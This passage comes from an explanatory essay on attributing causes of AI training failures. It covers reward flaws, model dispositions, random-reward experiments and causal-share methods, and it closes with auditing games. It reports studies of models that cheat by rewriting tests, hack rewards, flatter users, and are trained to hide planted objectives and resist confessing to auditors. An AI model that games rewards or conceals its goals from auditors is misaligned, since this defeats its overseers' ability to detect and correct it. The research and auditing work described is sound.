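But the importance of the prior disposition depends on the training method. The difference did not appear when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on bad answers written by people or other models. GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree with and without safety training, as would be expected if the new answers simply replaced the old habits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it has written itself.

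Khalifa and colleagues, whose puzzles let a model rewrite the test, varied how strongly models were disposed to cheat. They gave three small models 2,000 worked examples each, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent showed cheating, and then trained all of them on the same flawed reward. Cheating began latest in the models that had seen the fewest cheating examples. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate ended at around 80 percent regardless of the share of cheating examples. In Qwen2.5-3B, it levelled off at about 19 percent after the smallest share and at roughly 45 to 52 percent after the larger ones.

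The measured effect of the earlier examples would therefore depend on when in training someone measured it. The three Llama runs would have looked very different partway through training, but they looked much the same by the end.

### Rewards decided by chance

Random rewards, which Clay and colleagues also used, provide an extreme test of how much the model matters. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which produced the gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B mentioned earlier. They trained ten models on maths problems with five different rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 percent on the MATH-500 benchmark, improved with all of them:

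| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50 percent | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Other models responded differently. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2 made significant gains only when correct answers earned the reward. The choice of reward therefore seems to matter a great deal in experiments on OLMo2 but hardly at all in experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

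A habit that Qwen's maths models had before this training partly explains the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to work through the problem in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, far more often than its answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 percent.

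Shao and colleagues tested whether the habit of reasoning in code caused the improvement by making models, without any training, begin every answer with a statement that they would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. More code helped only the models that were good at this kind of reasoning.

Another experiment withheld the reward from any answer that contained the word "python". With this rule added, the reward for using the box no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT, by contrast, had got worse when rewarded for the box alone but gained 8.9 points with the rule added. It wrote code in 98 percent of its answers and was usually wrong when it did.

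Code doesn't fully explain the gains, since rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score just as much with the rule against Python as without it. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

### Why random rewards have any effect

The training method in these experiments, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the scores are random, good and bad answers are equally likely to score above that average, so the updates should cancel out on average.

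In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much an update can increase the probability of each word. A limit of 20 percent lets a word's probability rise from 50 percent to 60 percent, but only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write, such as Python code. When they turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse.

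Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, think that a model's strength on the training problems matters more than clipping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of words, and the model often improved without it. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model went from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, though its training later broke down. It also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B probably had similar exposure to the test problems but made no comparable gain.

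Chen and colleagues support this with a calculation. If n of a group's G answers are correct, replacing a correct reward with a random one loses, on average, this much of the signal in favour of the correct answers:

expected loss = n(G − n)/G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct, so a strong model loses less. The formula measures this loss relative to training on a correct reward. It helps explain why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why they would improve it.

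A third explanation is that the model had memorized the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of the text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on uninformative rewards pushes Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results partly support this. On a 2024 maths competition, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points and correct ones by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

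But memorization can't explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used newly generated arithmetic problems, so there were no benchmark answers to memorize. Its comparison of two saved stages of OLMo-2, mentioned earlier, also controls for the quality of the answers, because both stages trained on the same answers. The later stage had processed 5 billion more tokens (short pieces of text), from a higher-quality mixture.

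| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier stage | Average gain, later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later stage | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Each figure averages 16 runs, which varied widely. In the most successful run, the later stage went from 13.5 to 80 percent. The difference between the columns must come from the model that was learning, and the difference between the rows shows that the answers also mattered.

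Whether a model benefits from an uninformative reward can also depend on the prompt and the task. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised a later-stage OLMo-2 model's score on real problems from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, the score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested.

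The three explanations may be compatible, since clipping, strength and memory could each matter in different models. Any of them would fit the view that these rewards brought out existing abilities instead of teaching new ones.

### How much of an improvement is due to the reward?

Even a correct reward can affect one model much more than another. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared two OLMo stages that both solved 3.5 percent of the problems before training. With the same correct reward, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other 55 percent. So even if two starting models misbehave equally often, a new reward may affect them differently.

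The retraining test can therefore overstate how much of a model's improvement comes from the information in the reward. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, but rewarding it at random raised the score by 21.4. The information accounts for only the remaining 7.7 points, or about a quarter of the gain. In OLMo2, random rewards brought little or no benefit, so nearly all of the gain from rewarding correct answers can be credited to the information.

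The apparent gain from a reward also depends on the model's score before training. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to prompts that even irrelevant placeholder text could sometimes give it a high score without any training. A different prompt alone might therefore have produced some of the gain attributed to the reward. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who report better reasoning after reinforcement learning should at least show that the trained model beats the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

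These experiments measured maths scores, so they don't show that a random reward would reduce cheating or flattery. But the same control would work for those failures. If an engineer corrects a reward and the cheating stops, she could train another copy of the model on random rewards for the same number of steps. If that copy stops cheating too, the corrected reward wasn't needed to stop it.

*Checking the Checkers* recommends random-reward controls and tests on more than one family of models. Of the 46 studies it reviewed that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is often unclear whether their conclusions about rewards apply to other models.

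## Is it meaningful to name one cause, or to give each a percentage?

The estimate that about a quarter of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement was due to the information in its reward comes from a single subtraction. It is valid only if the information would have added the same amount whatever else the training did. Two causes of a failure often depend on each other, which makes dividing the blame harder, and alignment researchers disagree about whether to try. Epidemiologists and geneticists had much the same argument decades earlier.

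### What "primarily" could mean

Besides the rule about high and low scores, *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers a looser definition, which attributes the failure to either the training rewards or the inductive biases, depending on which "primarily" caused it. Ngo measures this by how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour.

This definition doesn't depend on rewards that nobody gave. It also allows for degrees, so an engineer can say that a failure was mostly due to the reward while recognizing that other things mattered. It gives the expected answer in CoinRun, where no change to the scores on the original levels could have distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

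The size of the required reward change is a less useful guide in the worked example with both faults, where the starting model gives the bad answer 20 percent of the time and the reward gap is +3 (in units of β). Getting the failure rate down to 1 percent would take a gap of about −3.2, which is a change of 6.2. Of that, 3 removes the flaw in the reward and 3.2 counteracts the model's existing tendency to give the bad answer. If a model that starts with a failure rate of only 1 percent is trained on a terrible reward with a gap of +10, getting back to 1 percent takes a change of 10. This change is larger, yet the reward is entirely to blame. So the size of the change can't identify the main cause unless someone first separates the part that corrects the reward from the part that compensates for the model.

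Ngo partly avoids this problem by also asking how easy the correction would be. But that depends on what engineers know how to do. Rewards currently depend on a system's behaviour, and Ngo mentions speculative proposals to reward or penalize its activations as well. If those work, many failures that now count as inner will count as failures to penalize the right activations. Ngo considers this an advantage of the definition, because making an obscure failure easier to understand is a step towards fixing it.

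That attitude makes sense for someone deciding what to work on next, but less sense for someone investigating a past failure, because the cause of ChatGPT's goblins in 2026 shouldn't change if somebody invents a new training method in 2028.

A similar difficulty arises for systems that keep learning after deployment. If new rewards quickly change such a system's goals, Ngo would blame a bad outcome mainly on the rewards the designers chose during deployment. If the goals resist new rewards, the explanation lies in the original training or the inductive biases. Ngo asks whether "quickly" means 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, and answers that the concept describes a spectrum and doesn't need a boundary. That seems right, but it leaves open which cause to name in an incident report that allows only one.

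### Shah's case for dropping the labels

Rohin Shah, who gave researchers the pull-request quiz, thought asking for the primary cause was better than comparing objectives, but hard to make precise because there is often no single root cause. In the discussion below his post, he asked how many pieces of bad feedback it takes before a goal failure counts as a reward failure. The question needs answering because any large training run will contain some bad feedback, but nobody has a good answer.

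Shah would keep the distinction for planning. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback, then build a process that provides it. They would also search for unfamiliar situations in which the system would act badly, and address these by adding them to the training or changing the system's architecture. The first job resembles the old problem of getting the reward right, and the second resembles that of getting the system to learn the right goal. Developers can do both jobs badly in the same project, and no one has to decide which one "really" failed. Even for planning, Shah would avoid the words "outer" and "inner" and discuss narrower topics, such as the quality of the feedback, the distribution of the data, and information that the model has and its overseers lack.

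He accepted that some cases are clear, and he classed CoastRunners as a reward failure and CoinRun as a goal failure.

One commenter defended the labels for training in which the feedback depends only on outward behaviour. The commenter's test is whether the system was ever rewarded during training for doing something its programmers didn't want. That didn't happen in either of the quiz scenarios, so both are goal failures and the inconsistency disappears. The commenter agreed that the labels stop meaning much once the feedback also depends on the system's thoughts. The defence therefore covers only training on behaviour alone, which the commenter thought was almost certainly a terrible plan.

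Shah replied that one could extend the definition even to the other kind. He questioned how useful the labels are, since most failures will be some complicated mixture.

The commenter's test is practical because investigators can apply it by searching the training records. But finding bad feedback there doesn't show that it contributed to the failure. In the puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, six of the eight models trained on the flawed reward never learned to exploit it. If one of those six later misbehaved in some other way, the records would contain a flawed reward that might have had nothing to do with the misbehavior.

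### Listing every fault

In *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023), a course project, Yi-Yang takes a different lesson from Ngo and Shah, that we should keep asking for causes but stop expecting only one. Yi-Yang looks for faults in the reward, the training environment and the learning algorithm, and reports all of them.

One example in Yi-Yang's essay is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of AI agents. The hiders exploited a glitch to throw a ramp that the seekers needed to win out of the play area. The usual diagnosis is a flawed reward, because the hiders were rewarded for exploiting the glitch. Yi-Yang points out that the environment was faulty too, since its physics should not have let anyone remove the ramp. For CoinRun, the essay lists three possible causes: the coin's fixed position, a reward that might have included a speed bonus,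 and an algorithm that may have settled on one strategy too early.

Such a list is more informative than a label, but it can easily include things that made no difference. For example, adding the speed bonus would probably have changed nothing, because an agent that ran right as fast as possible on the original levels would have collected the bonus as well. An item belongs on a list of causes only if changing it would have changed the failure, and showing that takes an experiment or at least a good argument.

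Yi-Yang also worried that the approach might seem obvious to an experienced engineer, that training can never cover everything, and that it was unclear where a system that deliberately deceives its trainers belonged on the list. In another example, an agent cut down trees faster than they could grow back, and later learned to chop more slowly. Yi-Yang could find nothing clearly wrong with the reward or the environment.

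One reader objected that the list of root causes doesn't help with planning, because solving every item on it wouldn't necessarily solve the whole problem. By contrast, people can hope to make AI safe by solving the reward problem and the goal problem separately and combining the solutions. The reader conceded that the usual labels might not explain much about an individual failure, such as a classifier that was meant to detect tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

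The objection is correct, but it isn't a reason to avoid lists in an investigation, which aims to explain something that has already happened. A more serious weakness is that a list doesn't show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update was essentially a list, and readers couldn't tell from it whether the thumbs-up reward caused nearly all of the problem or hardly any of it. The natural next step is to assign a number to each cause.

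### Percentages that add up to more than 100

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use invented rates of head and neck cancer to show that the percentages assigned to each cause can add up to more than 100. The rates per 100,000 person-years are 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among people who only drink, 4 among people who only smoke, and 12 among people who do both. Without smoking, the people who do both would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases. Without alcohol they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 percent. The total is 142 percent because cases that needed both causes are counted twice, and with more causes the total has no upper limit.

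People keep forgetting that the percentages attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100. In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40 percent of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and concluded that far less than 40 percent was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this a fallacy, because a chemical at work and a cigarette can both contribute to the same tumour. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the same kind of subtraction in breast cancer research, where some people took a figure of 25 percent for the major risk factors to mean that 75 percent of the disease was unexplained. According to *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, clear refutations of this reasoning go back 80 years.

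In the worked example, the failure rate is 1 percent with neither fault, 17 percent with the flawed reward alone, 20 percent with the bad disposition alone, and 83 percent with both. When both faults are present, repairing the reward alone would remove 76 percent of the failures, and repairing the disposition alone would remove 80 percent. An engineer who had tested only the reward repair might wrongly conclude that the disposition accounts for at most 24 percent.

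The model behind this reasoning comes from a 1976 paper by Kenneth Rothman. According to *Educational note*, earlier definitions in epidemiology dealt with one cause at a time. Rothman described sets of conditions that together are enough to produce a disease. Each condition in a set is called a component cause, and several different sets can produce the same disease.

People with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria, for example, can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is in most foods that contain protein, and the build-up damages the brain. A suitable diet prevents the damage, though many people think of it as purely genetic. The gene and an ordinary diet are both necessary, so each accounts for 100 percent of the damage.

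In these terms, a flawed reward and a bad disposition are components of one set when a failure needs both, and each completes its own set when either would be enough. The worked example probably contains both kinds of failure. Suppose someone could replay the same 100 conversations under all four conditions, and that neither fault ever prevents a failure. With both faults, 83 conversations go wrong, one of which would have gone wrong with neither. The reward alone produces 16 of the other 82 failures, and the disposition alone produces 19. If those two groups don't overlap, 47 failures needed both faults, and if they overlap as much as possible, 63 did. The four failure rates alone aren't enough to determine where the true number lies between 47 and 63.

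### Bricks, mortar and yellow shanks

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argues that there is a more basic problem than double counting. When causes interact, a single result cannot be divided into shares. If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Likewise, nobody can say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment.

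Geneticists could not say how much of one person's height came from genes, so they asked instead how much of the variation in height between people went with differences in their genes. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

Rothman and Greenland give a simple example in which two farmers observe their birds correctly but name different causes for the same trait. The trait, yellow shanks in certain fowl, requires both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees the trait in only one, and calls it genetic. The other keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, sees the trait only in those fed yellow corn, and calls it environmental.

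AI laboratories can easily end up like the two farmers. Suppose two laboratories each train many models, and all of the models follow the 1/20/17/83 table. At the first laboratory half the rewards are flawed, but only 2 percent of the starting models have the bad disposition. At the second, half the starting models have the bad disposition and 2 percent of the rewards are flawed. Within each laboratory the two faults occur independently. These are the shares of the variation in failure rates between runs:

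| Share of variation | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 61% | 22% |
| Disposition | 30% | 71% |
| Interaction | 9% | 8% |

The first laboratory would call this mainly a reward problem and the second would call it mainly a model problem, even though a model with both faults fails 83 percent of the time in both laboratories. Both would also conclude that the interaction between the faults hardly matters, even though more than half of the increase in the failure rate from 1 to 83 percent depends on it.

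Shares of variation also don't predict what an intervention will do. A trait can be 100 percent heritable, meaning that genes account for all the variation in it, and a simple change to the environment may still alter it greatly. Lewontin thought that researchers should instead study the underlying table, which in genetics lists the result for each combination of genes and environment. For a training failure, the equivalent is the table of four failure rates.

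In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, Northcott (2006) notes the wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit in a single case. Northcott still thinks a better measure is possible, and proposes another definition of causal efficacy to replace shares of variation in populations.

Lewontin allowed an exception when each cause has the same effect regardless of the other, because the shares then no longer depend on the population in this misleading way. The worked example meets that condition on the log-odds scale, where the flawed reward adds 3 and the disposition adds 3.2. So it is correct to say that the reward contributed 48 percent of the increase in log-odds and the disposition 52 percent.

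In percentage points, though, the two faults together add 82 points, 47 of which come from their interaction. Switching to log-odds hides those 47 points but doesn't change how effective either repair is.

### Splitting the interaction

Giving the two faults percentages that add up to 100 requires dividing the 47 points between them. One way is to add the faults one at a time and credit each with the increase that follows. If the disposition is added first, it gets 19 points and the reward gets the other 63, or 77 percent. If the reward is added first, it gets 16 points, or about 20 percent. The order in which the faults arose in training doesn't determine which split is right, because coming first doesn't make the disposition any less necessary.

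The Shapley rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a coalition among its members, averages over all the orders. For the reward the calculation is

(16 + 63)/2 = 39.5 points

and for the disposition it is

(19 + 66)/2 = 42.5 points

These add up to the full 82, so the reward gets 48 percent and the disposition gets 52 percent. With two causes, the rule always gives each cause its separate effect plus half the interaction.

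This method counts nothing twice, gives no blame to a factor that never makes a difference, and gives equal blame to two factors that play identical roles. If two departments have to share the cost of a failure, it is a reasonable way to divide it. But the equal split is a decision about fairness, and no experiment could show that 23.5 of the 47 points actually came from the reward.

The percentages also depend on how the engineer describes the causes. Suppose a failure occurs only when the starting model has a bad disposition and the reward has two separate flaws. The reward gets half the blame if the engineer counts it as one cause, but two thirds if the engineer counts each flaw separately and gives each of the three causes a third.

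The percentage also depends on which reward the flawed one is compared with. The 48 percent figure comes from comparing it with a reward that scores good and bad answers equally. If we instead use a reward that penalizes the bad answer, with a gap of −3 instead of 0, the flawed reward's share rises to 59 percent. The log-odds share rises to 65 percent, so the earlier agreement between the two methods was a coincidence.

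Worst of all for an engineer, the Shapley share says very little about what a repair will achieve. The next table applies it to the patterns worked out from the formula:

| Pattern | Reward's Shapley share | Failures removed by repairing only the reward | Failures removed by repairing only the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Either enough | 51% | 10% | 8% |
| Each adds to the other | 48% | 76% | 80% |

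The reward gets about half the blame in every row, but repairing it might remove nearly all the failures or hardly any. A manager who read "48 percent reward" would probably expect the repair to remove 48 percent of the failures, but it doesn't in any row.

*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that one event can be more of a cause than another. Philosophers have proposed many ways to measure degrees of causation, and these give very different results. Some assess how necessary a cause was, and others how close it came to being sufficient. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because nothing could have burned without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started the fire if the lightning had not. But the lightning came much closer to being sufficient, because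 forests are always full of oxygen and seldom burn.

Baron and colleagues' own paper is another example. One author might have had the idea without which the paper would not exist, another might have put in the most hours, and a third might have written most of the words. If asked who contributed more, they would ask, "More what?" They recommend using the underlying quantity directly, such as hours worked or words written, and see no benefit in converting it into an amount of causation.

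Supporters of degrees of causation reply that people need them to assign responsibility, because it seems right to blame one polluter more than another. Baron and colleagues answer that the worse polluter deserves more blame because it caused more pollution, which doesn't require it to be more of a cause. Their argument applies most directly to particular events, such as a chatbot flattering one user on one occasion, and they find it plausible that one *kind* of thing can be a stronger cause than another in a population. But their advice also works for failure rates. It is clearer and more useful to say "repairing the reward takes failures from 83 to 20 percent" than "the reward was 48 percent responsible".

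### When the reward works through the disposition

The calculations so far assumed that the model had the disposition before training. When the causes form a chain, the flawed reward creates the disposition, so giving each a share of the failure makes even less sense. Someone may still want to know how much of the reward's effect came through the disposition.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele published a method for questions like this in 2014. One of his examples is a genetic variant associated with both smoking and lung cancer. The variant might raise the risk of cancer by leading people to smoke more, by making each cigarette more dangerous, by both together, or in a way unrelated to smoking. His four-way decomposition gives each possibility its own term.

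For a training failure, let p be the failure rate. Its first subscript is 1 if the reward was flawed and 0 if it was correct, and its second is 1 if the trained model has the habit and 0 if it doesn't. Let m₁ be the chance that training on the flawed reward leaves a model with the habit, and m₀ the chance with the correct reward. Let I stand for the interaction, p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. Then

total effect of the reward = (p₁₀ − p₀₀) + I·m₀ + I·(m₁ − m₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)·(m₁ − m₀)

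Suppose the flawed reward gives a coding model credit for passing tests by any means, the habit is a general tendency to game tests, and the failure is cheating on a new set of problems. Suppose also that the habit appears in 10 percent of models trained on the correct reward and 60 percent of those trained on the flawed one. With the four failure rates from the worked example, the flawed reward then raises the overall cheating rate from 2.9 to 56.6 percent, an increase of 53.7 percentage points.

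| Part of the reward's effect | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Would occur even without the habit | 17 − 1 | 16 |
| Needs the habit, in models that would have had it anyway | 47 × 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Needs the habit, in models that got it from the reward | 47 × 0.5 | 23.5 |
| Due to the habit alone, where the reward created it | 19 × 0.5 | 9.5 |

The effects in the bottom two rows pass through the habit and make up 61 percent of the total. Those in the middle two rows involve interaction and make up 53 percent. These figures overlap because both include the largest part, 23.5 points. An engineer who asked only how much of the effect went through the habit would not learn that most of this 61 percent also depended on something else the flawed reward had done to the model.

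A reward can influence later behaviour only by changing the policy, but the habit is just one of the changes it can make. The first row covers the effect of all the others, such as a few memorized tricks for particular kinds of test. If "the habit" meant the entire policy, the first row would be zero and there would be no separate effects to measure.

Calculating the parts is easy, but giving them a causal meaning requires strong assumptions. There must be no unmeasured factor that influences both the reward and the failure, the reward and the habit, or the habit and the failure. Randomly assigning rewards to training runs rules out such factors for the first two pairs but not the third, because the habit isn't randomly assigned. The reward also must not create a common cause of the habit and the failure, which is hard to believe for a language model. For example, training on a flawed reward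 could make a model better at exploring files, which could help it both acquire a habit of cheating and cheat successfully.

An engineer needs fewer assumptions to calculate only how much the reward's effect would shrink if she could reliably keep the habit out of every model. It would fall from 53.7 points to the 16 in the first row. She can calculate this 37.7-point reduction without knowing how it divides among the other three rows, but she still has to rule out unmeasured common causes of the habit and the failure. If some parts of the effect are positive and others negative, percentages stop making sense because one part can exceed the total.

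### When a single-cause verdict is sound

Some failures have one cause worth naming. Suppose the failure rate is 1 percent with neither fault, 2 percent with the bad disposition alone, 80 percent with the flawed reward alone and 89 percent with both. The order in which the faults are introduced barely matters, because the flawed reward accounts for 90 percent of the increase if it comes first and 99 percent if it comes second. Repairing the reward removes 98 percent of the failures, while repairing the disposition removes only 10 percent, so naming the reward as the cause leaves out almost nothing important.

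Naming the flawed reward as the single cause is justified here because the reward alone produces nearly the whole failure and the misgeneralized goal alone produces nearly none of it. Both conditions matter. When the failure needs both faults, repairing either one removes almost all of it. When either fault is enough, each produces nearly the whole failure on its own. An engineer who has tried only one repair therefore can't tell whether a single-cause verdict is justified. There is no natural cut-off for "nearly", which is a good reason to publish the failure rates next to the verdict.

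Naming one cause can also be meaningful when one cause produces the other. If the flawed reward reliably creates a bad habit in a model that started without one, and a correct reward doesn't, then the flawed reward caused the failure. Finding the habit in the trained model doesn't weaken that conclusion, because the reward caused the failure by creating the habit.

The verdict must also name the comparison case. The Llama model, for example, learned from Mishra and colleagues' biased questions to keep choosing A. If it is compared with the copy trained on shuffled answers, the cause of the failure was the position of the answers. If it is compared with the larger Qwen2.5 models, which mostly resisted the same biased training, the cause was something about Llama. Both statements are true, and "the training data caused it" is incomplete without "compared with the same model trained on shuffled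 answers".

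## How should conflicting verdicts be weighed?

An engineer who knew the failure rate for every combination of faults could usually tell whether to single out one cause. In practice, she often has only two or three test results that seem to conflict. She can first check whether they really do and how often each test is wrong, then work out which pattern of causes best fits all the results.

### Do the results conflict at all?

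The two tests of the made-up racing boat seemed to disagree only because the engineer shortened their results to "it was the reward" and "it was the goal". It is safer to record each result as a comparison, such as "correcting the reward cut this model's failure rate from 40 percent to 3 percent", and then look for a combination of causes that would explain all the comparisons.

Other conflicts are real. Suppose one engineer erases a suspected feature from a model and the cheating stops, but a colleague erases the same feature and the cheating continues. They may have used different checkpoints from the training run or counted different things as cheating. The evidence on GPT-5.5's goblin habit seemed contradictory partly because one tester asked direct questions, while the habit showed up in metaphors. If the engineers can't find such a difference, at least one result is probably wrong,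 and they need to know how far to trust each test.

### Auditing games with a planted goal

An engineer can check a retraining test by repeating it with new random seeds, and a shift test by trying new situations. Internal evidence is harder to check because nobody knows for certain what goals an ordinary model has. Researchers therefore plant a goal in a model and see whether auditors who don't know the goal can find it.

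Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the target, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, got its goal. Its early training included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

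*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. AI agents have done worse. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

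Access to the training data made a big difference in the earlier games, because auditors could search it for the documents that had planted the goal. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested auditing agents without this access. Their tool consists of one network trained to describe a model's activations in words and another trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. Agents with the tool won 12 to 15 percent of the time, and agents without it won less than 3 percent. These agents differed from those in the earlier games, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

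Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that agents did better with only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, than with the data from every stage. When the agents had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that misalignment starts there. An engineer convinced that the reward is at fault could make the same mistake by looking mostly at the reward.

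Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
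| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many raw texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that got the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped with some models and hurt with others. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered success by 3 or 4 points on models that had received the stronger kind. The investigators also did not always follow up on useful clues. When one tool found features related to programming tests in a model that wrote expected test results straight into its code, they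 kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

These rates also make the investigator look more accurate than it is, because it could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. An engineer with ten hypotheses about a real model would still have to find out which was correct.

### Misses and false alarms

At these success rates, an unsuccessful search proves little. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and her investigator finds 35.5 percent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39 percent.

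But tests can also give false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B with no planted goal falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that didn't know whether a model had a planted quirk. When the prompt forbade a Llama with no planted quirk to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found no quirk only 8 percent of the time, and typically reported a made-up goal of maximizing user engagement. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time.

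If an auditor reports a goal in 92 percent of clean models, another such report is very weak evidence that a model has one. Even if the auditor also reported a goal in every model that had one, its report would raise the probability of a goal from 50 percent to only 52 percent. An engineer should therefore run the same internal-evidence test on a comparable model that doesn't have the failure. Human review may also help. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind audit of five models. A person working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly, while the automated auditor alone found only one of the three saboteurs.

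### Planted goals and natural ones

Researchers usually plant a goal by training a model briefly on a narrow set of examples. A goal planted this way may leave clearer traces than one that develops over a whole training run. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a fixation on submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others.

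One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the model's original training on preferences, which is closer to how a natural habit might arise. These models were often among the hardest to interpret. Other models learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. A tool that answers questions about activations identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in these models and 41.1 percent of the time in models trained more directly.

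A tool's success rate on planted goals could be higher or lower than its success rate on natural ones. It could be lower because planting a goal can damage a model, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that this damage can make the goal harder to read. They re-examined 19 of the models with planted quirks, using a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into likely words. The method worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

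The most direct evidence on natural behaviour is discouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers because of the function's parameter names, "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30.

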